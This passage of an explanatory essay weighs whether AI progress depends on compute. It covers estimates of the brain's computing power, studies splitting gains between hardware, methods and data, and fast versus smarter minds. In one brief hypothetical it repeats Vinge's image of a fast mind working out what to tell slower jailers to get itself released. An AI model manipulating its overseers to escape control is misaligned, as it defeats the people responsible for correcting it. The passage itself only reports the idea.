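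Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pointed out that these examples were not a fair sample. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis and speech recognition because those fields seemed to need so much processing power. They had chosen problems that they thought were hard because of how much a program had to know, and faster machines gave no particular reason to expect progress on those. Moravec answered that these researchers had made a "giant mistake" in trying to copy only the conscious surface of thought. He said that most intuition is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. But more processing power does not by itself supply that much knowledge.

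Hanson then argued that if processing power sets the pace, a government could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec worked through an example in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary computers achieve human-level AI in year 20. Dismissing seven-eighths of them and spending the savings on hardware could bring the date forward to year 17. Keeping only ten could bring it forward to year 14, but he did not believe ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then. Hanson replied that they needed a production function for the rate of successful trials, with machines and researchers as its inputs. Moravec had by then accepted that both matter, but he still thought computing power was the scarcer of the two in 1998.

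### Carlsmith's range

Joseph Carlsmith (2020), a philosopher by training, revisited the question for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, he tried to estimate how much computation would be enough for any mental task a brain can do. He compared this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are sufficient for such a bridge, though a better design might need far fewer.

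He gave most weight to a calculation based on the brain's signals. A brain has roughly 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses. An average neuron probably fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so about 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals cross synapses every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 floating-point operations (FLOP) to reproduce the effect of each signal, matching the whole brain would take 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second. He thought that learning, and slower or less precise kinds of signalling, would probably not add much to this.

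The firing rate also affects Moravec's 1976 figure for the whole brain. The formula he used gives about 11 bits a second, not 1,000, for a neuron that fires at random about once a second. This correction shrinks the gap between the brain and the PDP-10 by a factor of about 90, to some tens of thousands.

Carlsmith's second method was to take a part of the brain whose function computers can imitate and scale up from it, as Moravec had done. He objected that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion. For instance, it anticipates movement and adapts to different lighting. Neural networks that predict its output more closely might need 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina. The brain is between 1,000 and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares volume, neurons, synapses or energy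 use. Scaling up Moravec's figure gives 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second for the brain, and scaling up the figures for the neural networks gives 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup>. A similar calculation from programs that classify photographs gave 10<sup>13</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup>, though Carlsmith called some of the inputs "very made-up".

A third method started from the brain's energy use, which is about 20 watts. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Computers built from present kinds of circuit erase bits whenever they calculate, so even an ideal one could perform no more than about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP per second on 20 watts. The brain may erase fewer bits, so this is not a firm ceiling. Carlsmith also mentioned, without checking them, two estimates based on how fast information travels within the brain. One was 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP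 per second or less, and the other was 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup>.

He concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10<sup>21</sup>. Both figures assume the right software, "which may be very hard to create". The range is wide because neuroscientists know little, and have not reached a consensus, about which details of a neuron's behaviour matter.

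### What present hardware can do

The table compares these estimates with machines built from Rubin, NVIDIA's current data-centre GPU. The speeds are NVIDIA's own peak figures for 16-bit numbers. A FLOP is not the same as one of Moravec's instructions, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

| | Operations per second | Memory in bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, Moravec 1998 | 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> |
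| Brain, Carlsmith's best guess | 10<sup>15</sup> | no estimate |
| One Rubin GPU | 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 2.9 × 10<sup>11</sup> |
| Rack of 72 GPUs | 2.9 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 2.1 × 10<sup>13</sup> |
| 100-megawatt data centre, 40,000 GPUs | 1.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> |

One chip is 40 times as fast as Moravec's estimate for the brain and four times as fast as Carlsmith's. A single rack exceeds the top of Carlsmith's main range. Moravec's forecast for cheap machines was also nearly right about speed. The RTX 5090, a video-game graphics card that went on sale in 2025 for about $2,000, performs about 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second on 32-bit numbers.

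Memory has fallen far behind processing power. Holding the 100 terabytes that Moravec estimated for a brain would take about 350 Rubin chips, or about 3,000 of the gaming cards. He had expected memory and speed to keep growing together, but for its speed, the Rubin has about 14,000 times less fast memory than his ratio would require. The 100-megawatt data centre has the processing power of 1.6 million of Moravec's brains but only enough GPU memory for 120. Including the slower memory attached to the ordinary processors would raise that to about 420. If both of his estimates are right, machines now lack memory, not processing power. But the estimate of one byte per synapse is no firmer than the others, and a program might store the same knowledge more compactly than a brain does.

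The largest sites go well beyond this. The biggest AI data centre in November 2026, at New Carlisle in Indiana, could draw about 1,037 megawatts for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI had projected that Colossus 2, a Tennessee site with slightly less power, would have the computing capacity of 1.4 million H100s in 2026. The H100, an older Nvidia GPU, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so Colossus 2 would perform about 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup>. This exceeds even the amount that Carlsmith thought a brain was unlikely to need.

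### What the arrival of that hardware settles

If these estimates are anywhere near correct, a shortage of processing power can no longer explain why a finished AI system fails at something people can do. It was a doubtful explanation even in 2020, when the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku performed about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second. McCarthy's test now applies to almost any mental task. A company with the right program could run it on present machines, slowly if necessary, and show that it worked.

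Training a program can take far more computation than running it. Carlsmith's longer report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10<sup>10</sup> operations to label one picture but took about 10<sup>19</sup> to train, a billion times as many. A machine that can run a human-level AI may therefore have far too little processing power to train one. A machine can also have enough processing power for a program but too little memory. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich could not store the 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths in his brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every step.

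A person's learning gives one estimate of how much computation training should take. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, a brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> operations in its first thirty years. The 100-megawatt data centre could do as many in under two hours at peak speed. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train Llama 3.1, nearly 40 times as many, yet the model can't do everything a thirty-year-old can. This suggests that people have a much more efficient way of learning, as Sutskever argued.

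That conclusion could be wrong for two reasons. First, Carlsmith's best guess for the brain may be far too low. Second, people begin life with a brain that evolution has already shaped, so thirty years of experience may correspond to only the last stage of training. Moravec guessed that evolution had needed no more than 10<sup>18</sup> "survival experiments" to produce natural intelligence. Nobody knows how much computation it would take to repeat the useful part of that process, or how much of it engineers could skip.

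The brain estimates also do not settle the dispute about research. Modern neural networks succeeded only after powerful chips became available, which is roughly what Moravec expected and what McCarthy had allowed for. How much of the later progress came from compute and how much from new methods has to be measured and cannot be inferred from the size of the brain.

### Bigger brains of the same design

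If humans became smarter than other primates mainly by evolving a larger version of the standard primate brain, then adding hardware to a machine without changing its design might also make it smarter.

Moravec gave a version of this in 1976, using rough numbers of neurons. By his estimate, about a hundred neurons control most animals that stay in one place, and a thousand are enough for a slug or a worm. A million are associated with the fast but stereotyped behaviour of a bee, a billion with vision that forms images, and a hundred billion with intelligence near the human level. McCarthy warned against using what animals have as a guide to what machines need, because engineers could reach some designs that evolution cannot.

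Genetics strengthens the argument. Moravec noted in 1998 that an insect's genome contains a few hundred million bits, enough to specify every connection among its hundred thousand neurons. The human genome contains only a few billion bits, too few to specify every connection among about a hundred billion neurons. It must mostly specify regular, repeated structures, which experience then adapts. Evolution could enlarge such a brain without many new genetic instructions.

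Actual counts support this for primates. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues made these counts by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension and counting the cell nuclei in samples.

| | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Marmoset | 0.6 billion | 0.25 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
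| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

In primates, the number of neurons rises almost in proportion to brain mass, and humans have about as many as expected for a primate brain of their size. Brain size also seems to matter for ability. In 2007, Robert Deaner and colleagues compared non-human primates on a variety of mental tests and found that a species' overall brain size predicted its performance better than its brain size relative to its body did.

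The elephant shows the limits of counting neurons. It has three times as many as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, and it has only about a third as many in the cortex. Volume is an even worse guide when brains differ in design. Moravec wrote that some birds match the most intelligent mammals, although flight keeps their brains small, which is awkward for his later decision to scale up from the retina by volume. Comparing species also reveals little about intelligence above the human level, because humans are the only species at the top of the scale, and they differ from the others in having language and a very long childhood as well as a large brain.

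In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies of more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores in humans. Brain volume is therefore associated with about 6% of the variation in scores (0.24 squared). The team also found signs that researchers had often left weak results unpublished. Other factors clearly matter a great deal, since men's brains are on average about a tenth larger than women's without a matching difference in average scores.

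A weak correlation between brain size and IQ can still be consistent with a large effect, because healthy adult brains do not differ much in size. If someone's brain is one standard deviation larger than average, which is very roughly 10%, a correlation of 0.24 predicts an IQ score about 3.6 points higher. If the extra volume caused the whole difference, and every further 10% added the same again, doubling the brain would add about 26 points. Both assumptions are uncertain. Good childhood nutrition, for example, could increase both brain size and test scores, and no human brain is close to twice the average size.

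The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a different objection in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). The rapid growth of the human brain was essentially over by about 150,000 years ago, before agriculture and, he believed, before language. The greatest increase in what people can do came much later, with brains no larger than before. Dennett attributed it to culture, which gives each brain habits and methods that other people have worked out, much as a programmer installs software on a computer. Moravec had made a similar concession in 1976 when he wrote that humans were probably not the most intelligent animals individually but had gained the most from culture. (McCarthy thought they probably were the most intelligent individually too.)

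Many researchers now date the first language earlier than Dennett did, though the date is uncertain. His argument does not depend on it, since writing, mathematics and science are all recent by any account. The argument still leaves a role for brain size. Chimpanzees raised in human homes have learned some signs but nothing like a full language, so an animal apparently needs a certain kind of brain before it can benefit much from human culture. A nearly human AI would already meet that requirement, so the closer precedent for it is the last ten thousand years, when people became vastly more capable without better hardware. But because their brains did not grow, we cannot tell from this history how much more they would have achieved with larger ones.

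## How much of AI's progress came from compute and how much from better methods

A chess program plays better as soon as it runs on a faster machine, but a language model mostly does not, because its weights stay the same. Some models do better when they use more compute while answering, but most of the benefit of extra compute has come through training. To separate the effects of compute and method, researchers therefore estimate what an older method would have achieved with a modern amount of training compute. They have mostly inferred this from records of past models, though some have recently retrained old designs on a small scale.

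### Putting a number on a better method

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from the size of its training run. The usual measure of performance is the loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to transformers of many sizes:

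*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The fitted values are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes about 6*ND* operations. With the best split of compute between model size and text, ten times as much compute reduces the part of the loss above *E* by about 30%.

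Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used the formula in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to estimate how much a real improvement in method helped. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had advised developers to use most of any extra compute to make the model larger. Hoffmann's team found that the amount of training text should grow about as fast as the model. For a training run of 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the two rules lead to very different models.

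| | Weights | Training tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 rule | 50 billion | 43 billion | 2.22 |
| 2022 rule | 5.8 billion | 373 billion | 2.12 |

A developer who follows the 2022 rule can reach a loss of 2.22 with 3.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, while the old rule needs 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>. The new rule is therefore 3.7 times as efficient, and the developer needs no new chips to benefit from it. Nearly every estimate of algorithmic efficiency likewise divides the compute an old method needs for some level of performance by the compute a new one needs.

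### Estimates from past models

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on Wikipedia articles or a standard collection of newspaper text. They fitted a scaling law whose second and third terms also shrink from year to year, so that a newer model gets a lower loss from the same number of weights and amount of text. By this fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval about 5 to 14 months), which is almost a threefold gain in efficiency per year.

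Over the nine years from 2014, this would amount to a factor of 22,000, or about 14 doublings. The compute developers actually used grew about a millionfold, or 20 doublings. Ho and colleagues also calculated how much adding each input improved the predicted performance, averaged over the possible orders of adding them. By this measure, compute accounted for 60 to 95% of the gains. This measure is the same kind of average as the 45% for the logic solvers, and it has the same weakness.

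Work on image recognition had already suggested that estimates of progress from better methods depend on the level of performance used as the standard. One group found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated a halving time of nine months. They argued that the earlier method tends to underestimate progress because AlexNet's performance is such a low standard.

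Estimates from 2025 are higher and even less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, who also led the 2024 study, collects several. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated a threefold gain per year, with a range of 2 to 40. A new study by Ho and others estimated sixfold with its main method, and tenfold and twentyfold with two alternatives. Aaron Scher's median estimate was 16, and his overall guess was 20, with a range of 2 to 200. Ho's own best guess is now tenfold, and he thinks the true figure has an 80% chance of being between 2 and 50.

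The ranges are wide partly because developers publish so little. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after the rival model Grok 4, performed about as well, and used perhaps a fifth of the training compute. If that comparison were typical of a month's progress, efficiency would grow by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million, per year. The fitted formulas are uncertain for a different reason. Ho's first study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and Parker Whitfill showed that without this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

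Agreement between estimates can also mislead when they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, compares three estimates with halving times of six to eight months. It argues that two concern the compute needed to train a model, while the third concerns the cost of running one, which has fallen mostly because of distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one).

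Ho himself found the high figures hard to believe. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold progress per year would make DeepSeek-V3's training about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Yet the two models have fairly similar designs, so either the estimates are wrong or the gains came from something other than a long series of inventions.

### Gains that exist only at large scale

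Gundlach and colleagues trained a small modern transformer, removed or reversed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The improvements included a better way of encoding each token's position in the text and a better procedure for adjusting the weights. Most of them reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

The improvements also helped less in combination than their separate gains suggested. Before transformers, the leading design for language was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which reads one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size summary of what it has read. Multiplying the separate gains implied that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. Generous allowances for three things the team did not test, including better training data, raised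 the total to about 76, which is still only about 1/290 of 22,000.

They trained each design at a range of sizes, which explained most of the gap. The loss above its minimum fell in proportion to *C*<sup>−0.093</sup> for the modern transformer and *C*<sup>−0.067</sup> for the LSTM, where *C* is the training compute. To match a transformer trained with compute *C*, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to *C*<sup>0.093/0.067</sup>, or about *C*<sup>1.39</sup>. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by 10<sup>0.39</sup>, or about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage grew from 7.9 times at a high loss to 29 times at a lower one. A transformer with four of the later improvements reversed had almost the same exponent as the modern one (−0.089), so those improvements help by about the same factor at every size.

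Switching from Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's also matters more at larger scale. By the formulas above, the two rules do equally well at 10<sup>19</sup> operations, and the factor of 3.7 appears only at about 10<sup>22</sup>.

The next table extends these curves to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, a typical amount for a notable model in 2023. Because the gains multiply, each share is a fraction of the logarithm of the total gain.

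| Change in method | Gain in efficiency | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| From the 2020 rule to the 2022 rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Together | 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the total, which is within a factor of 6.5 of the estimate from past models. For someone using only 10<sup>16</sup> operations, the gain since 2012 could be as small as twentyfold. Chips that double in performance every two years would improve more than that in a decade, by a factor of 32.

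The total of 3,360 is much less certain than the general pattern. The largest models in these experiments had only 29 million weights, and the final experiments took three days on eight GPUs, so extending the curves to 2023 models means extrapolating over several orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction could put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the measured losses at 10<sup>16</sup> operations held fixed. Researchers have also put far more effort into tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than the curve predicts. In all these variations, the same two changes still account for most of the gain.

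### Why this blurs the line between hardware and software

Suppose developers trained the same transformer design every year without improving it, but increased the compute about fourfold each time, in line with the recent trend. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency relative to an LSTM would still rise by about 63% a year, though its efficiency relative to the previous year's transformer would not rise. Anyone using the LSTM as the baseline would therefore report rapid software progress even though the software had not improved.

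Compute therefore produced part of the 22,000-fold gain that is credited to methods. But an LSTM with the compute of 2023 would have performed far worse than that year's transformers, so part of the gain that appears to come from compute is due to the invention of the transformer in 2017. As with the logic solvers, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between compute and methods.

If compute stopped growing, most of the measured gains in efficiency would stop too, because they came from using two inventions at ever larger scale. A third, similar invention could restart them, but nobody can predict when one will come. The finding is therefore evidence against steady software progress on a fixed number of chips, but it does not show that more chips would have been enough without the two inventions.

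### Compute and developers' own methods

If compute drives progress, the developer with the most compute should have the best model, but a company with better private techniques could lead with less if progress comes from methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares these explanations using data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It measures performance with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and adjusts the scores for lucky guesses.

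They converted each score *y* to its log-odds, ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)), and fitted this as the sum of the effects of training compute, release period and developer, plus a remainder specific to each model. Ten times as much compute added 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. The best model from the first year of their data, Meta's Llama 2, scored 30%, and the best from the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed +2.9, methods shared across the industry +0.7, and OpenAI's advantage over Meta +0.3. The remaining −1.3 arises because GPT-4.5 was less efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 was relative to Meta's.

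That percentage depends heavily on how much compute GPT-4.5 used, which OpenAI has not disclosed. The study uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, roughly a hundred times what Meta reported for Llama 3.1. If the true figure were a tenth of the estimate, compute would contribute +2.1 and the remainder would shrink to about −0.5. Llama 2 is also an odd starting point, because OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 four months earlier. But compute remained the largest factor when the team left out every model whose compute figure came from the same source as the GPT-4.5 estimate.

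Compute explains less of the difference between models when those below the frontier are included. Across all 809 models, it explained only 32% of the variation in scores and the developer explained 14%, while nearly half was not explained by compute, developer or release date. The team estimated that Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times as much. Models from the same company differed almost as widely, with one at the 90th percentile for efficiency getting 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th.

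Some of this apparent skill comes from compute used earlier to train another model. The study's main example of growing efficiency is Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which matched a Google model from early 2023 with a fiftieth of the compute. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a model with 15 billion weights and training the result to imitate the original. The compute figure appears to cover only the imitation training. Microsoft's small Phi models were likewise trained partly on text generated by larger models. These techniques greatly reduce the compute needed to reach a known level of ability, but they don't let a developer surpass the best existing model without training a bigger one.

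Compute can also grow without better hardware. In the 19 months between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, chips that double in performance every two years would have improved about 1.7-fold. Compute grew about 5,000-fold by the study's estimate. Even if that is a large overestimate, nearly all the growth came from using more chips for longer, which depends more on money than on advances in chip design. Companies could increase their spending this quickly because they started from a low level, and they can't do so indefinitely.

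The data also leave out reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, because nobody outside the companies that make them knows how much compute they use. When the team added ten of these models, progress at the frontier depended less on training compute, though it was still the largest factor.

### Better data

Most of these studies use "algorithms" to mean every source of progress except compute. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, by the researcher Beren Millidge, argues that this label is misleading because much of the non-compute progress comes from better training text. Early developers took whatever text they could find on the web. Developers now filter that text, choose the mix of subjects, and add text written by other models for training.

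In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained each of seven published model designs on each of seven public text collections, with one design and one collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The oldest collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newest consisted of text from most of the public web, filtered by a program trained to pick out text that improves models. With up to 10<sup>19</sup> operations per model, better data raised efficiency 12-fold over the six years, and better designs and training procedures raised it 3.7-fold.

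Using the newest data and the newest design together gave a gain of about 57% a year, or 15-fold over the six years. This is only a little more than the 12-fold gain from the data alone, and well short of the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying that by the design's 3.7-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues saw the same shortfall when they combined improvements. Multiplying the separately measured gains from different inventions therefore tends to exaggerate software progress.

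The measured advantage of data may not hold for the largest models. A small model has limited capacity and benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can absorb a lot of mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Patel and Han also think that their test undervalues work on model design. Much of that work has gone into keeping training stable across many thousands of chips, which saves nothing in a small experiment but makes a large one possible. A larger test in 2024, with 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> operations per model, had mixed results. Most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another, but the team claimed a tenfold gain for its own new collection.

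Data counts as software here, so if it accounted for most of the remainder, that would not directly support the hardware claim. But it would change what "better methods" means, because careful selection of text is slow, expensive work with steady returns, more like buying machines than inventing the transformer. Selection also has a limit, because filtering cannot add to what people have written. Developers hope that text written by models will fill the gap, but Patel and Han did not test whether it can.

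### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument from AI's history for relying on compute is the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. He wrote that researchers keep trying to build their own understanding of a subject into their programs. In his view, this helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but simpler, more general methods eventually overtake these programs because such methods can use the growing supply of computation. The two methods he had in mind were search, as in chess, and learning from data, as in speech recognition.

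The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in the same year that people were still contributing knowledge. The networks that transformed image recognition worked so well partly because their designers had built in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. This is a good objection to the idea that general methods need no human insight. But in 2020 researchers at Google trained a transformer that lacked most of this assumption, and with enough pictures it did better than the networks that had it. This result strongly supports Sutton's argument.

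The comparison of LSTMs and transformers supports Sutton's argument but also shows its limits. The transformer, which made better use of extra compute, won, and its lead grew with scale, as he would have predicted. But the LSTM is also a general learning method that learns everything from data and contains no theory of grammar. Sutton's rule gives no reason to prefer one over the other, yet at 2023 scale the transformer's advantage may have been equivalent to several hundred times more compute. AIXI*tl* is more general than either and can use any amount of computation, but it is hopeless in practice.

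The bitter lesson is mostly advice about software, which is to look for methods that keep improving as machines grow. It assumes that machines will keep growing. It supports the hardware claim only for someone who already has such a method, though people often quote it in support of that claim. Sutton is not sure that language models qualify. He told Patel in 2025 that they depend heavily on human knowledge, in the form of human-written text, and that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

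### Whether ideas are scarce again

Sutskever agrees that scaling worked but thinks its time as the main source of progress is over. In his November 2025 conversation with Patel, he divided the recent past into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. Scaling appealed to companies because they could be confident that buying more compute and data would give them a better model, whereas the results of hiring researchers were uncertain. As a result, he said, everyone pursued scaling, and there are now more companies than ideas.

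He said that in the 1990s researchers had good ideas but could not show that they worked, because their computers were too small. He thinks this is no longer true. AlexNet needed two GPUs, and the experiments that introduced the transformer never used more than 64, which he compared to about two of today's. He concluded that a company does not need the largest machines to show that a new idea works.

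Patel objected that the transformer became the standard design because it kept working as people trained it with more and more compute, not because of one small experiment. He argued that a company with fifty promising ideas can't tell which is the next transformer unless it can test them at that scale. He added that OpenAI reportedly spends five to six billion dollars a year on experiments, more than the three billion that Sutskever's company had raised. Sutskever answered that large companies divide their compute among many projects and products, and that his own had enough to convince itself and others that its ideas work.

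The evidence on scale includes a good example for each of them. Kaplan's team recommended the wrong balance between model size and data partly because its experiments were small, and nobody could have seen the effect of the mistake at 10<sup>19</sup> operations. This supports Patel. The transformer's steeper curve, however, showed up clearly in three days on eight GPUs. A small laboratory could have found it, though Gundlach and colleagues already knew which two designs to compare.

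After the interview, Sutskever clarified that he expects scaling to keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). This makes his view harder to test, since further progress from scaling does not count against it. He would be wrong if more compute and present methods alone enabled models to learn new skills as quickly and reliably as people do.

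The reasoning models that appeared from 2024 onwards don't fit neatly into either age. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built its flagship models o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o. If this is right, the gains over those 18 months came from reinforcement learning and from steadily increasing the compute for it, not from a larger first stage of training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first step to reasoning models improved results on science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in ordinary training compute would have. Sutskever pointed out that the original idea had not needed an exceptional amount of compute. By his account, within about a year companies seemed to be using more compute for reinforcement learning than for the first stage of training, because a method that had worked on a modest scale kept improving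 with more compute.

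## Speed: whether a faster mind is a smarter one

Reasoning models do better when they write more before answering, and a faster machine lets them write more in the same time. This seems to support Bostrom's claim that an AI would get smarter if its processor sped up and nothing else changed. After three doublings in speed, it could do in one hour the thinking that used to take eight. Whether it would be smarter depends on what it could do with the extra thinking.

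### The same thoughts sooner, or better thoughts

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge distinguished a faster mind from a smarter one in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a talk for a NASA symposium. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like a human one that runs much faster. Strong superhumanity would take more than a higher clock speed. He asked his audience to imagine a dog's mind running very fast and consider whether a thousand years of doggy living would "add up to any human insight". He allowed that the result might be different if the dog's mind were cleverly rewired first, but that would be a change of software.

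Weak superhumanity could still have large effects. Vinge imagined a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does. For every minute they experience, he has nearly two years to work out what to tell them to get himself released.

Bostrom made a similar division in his 2014 book. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, defines a speed superintelligence as one that does what a human does, but faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals can't. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's illustrations of speed. A mind running at 10,000 times human speed could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and one running at a million times human speed could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day.

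In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers assumes that speed and intelligence are conceptually independent, so an AI that becomes faster with no other relevant change has not become more intelligent. He distinguishes an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, from a speed explosion, in which they become faster but not more intelligent. In a speed explosion, human-level AIs design processors and double their speed every two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the total never exceeds four years. Physical limits would eventually stop the process.

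Chalmers then combines the two explosions by supposing that each generation is also 10% more intelligent than the last. After ten generations, the machines would be 1,024 times as fast and, if intelligence could be measured on such a scale, about 2.6 times as intelligent. Their speed would explain why this took less than four years, but the gain in intelligence would come from whatever else the designers changed.

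Hutter also distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, and points out that a gain in speed depends on the observer. If a simulated society and its whole environment ran twice as fast, its members would notice nothing. In his formal theory of intelligence, the environment always waits for the agent's next action, so an agent gains nothing by acting sooner. Real environments often do not wait, so a faster mind can achieve goals that a slower one would miss.

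### When extra time leads to better answers

A good chess player with an hour to think will find moves that she would miss in a minute, because she can consider more candidates, follow each one further, and go back when she notices a mistake. If her mind ran sixty times faster, she could do that hour's thinking in a minute. Speed can therefore improve the quality of her moves under a fixed deadline, and an opponent who didn't know she was thinking faster would see only that she played better.

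A faster mind can find better answers by trying more of them only if it can recognise a good one. A mathematician can use extra time to try many proofs because she can check each of them. Somebody forecasting an election ten years ahead could write a thousand forecasts but would have no way to tell which was right. The mind must also be able to form the necessary idea. A dog can't think of a proof, so thinking faster wouldn't help it find one.

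Even a mind that meets both conditions may have to wait for the outside world. Bostrom imagined that to a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, a dropped teacup would seem to take several hours to reach the carpet, though a fall from table height would seem to take slightly more than one. The same mind would wait over 800 years, by its own clock, to see the effect of a drug that takes a month to work.

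Given enough time, a fast mind might overcome some of these limits by improving itself. The reading group's summary distinguishes what a system can do directly from its indirect reach, which is what it can do by first building another kind of system. In Bostrom's account, speed and quality have the same indirect reach, because a fast human-level researcher could design a better mind. This is the strongest reason to think that speed would be enough, but the researcher would have to use fast hardware to produce new software, which a dog's mind could not do at any speed.

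### What a language model does with more time

Tests of inference-time compute come close to the case Bostrom described. They keep the model's weights fixed and let it produce more tokens before its final answer. A machine that ran twice as fast would let the model produce twice as many tokens in the same time.

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish several ways to use the extra tokens. A model can extend a single line of reasoning, for example when the program running it keeps it from stopping. It can also write many complete answers separately, and a program then selects one. Or a program can score unfinished answers, drop the weak ones and extend the promising ones. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds a case in which the model itself adjusts how long it reasons to suit the problem's difficulty.

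Repeated tries are the easiest to analyse. Let *p* be the probability that a model solves a particular problem on one try. If the tries are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the probability of at least one success is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

| Chance on one try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
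| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

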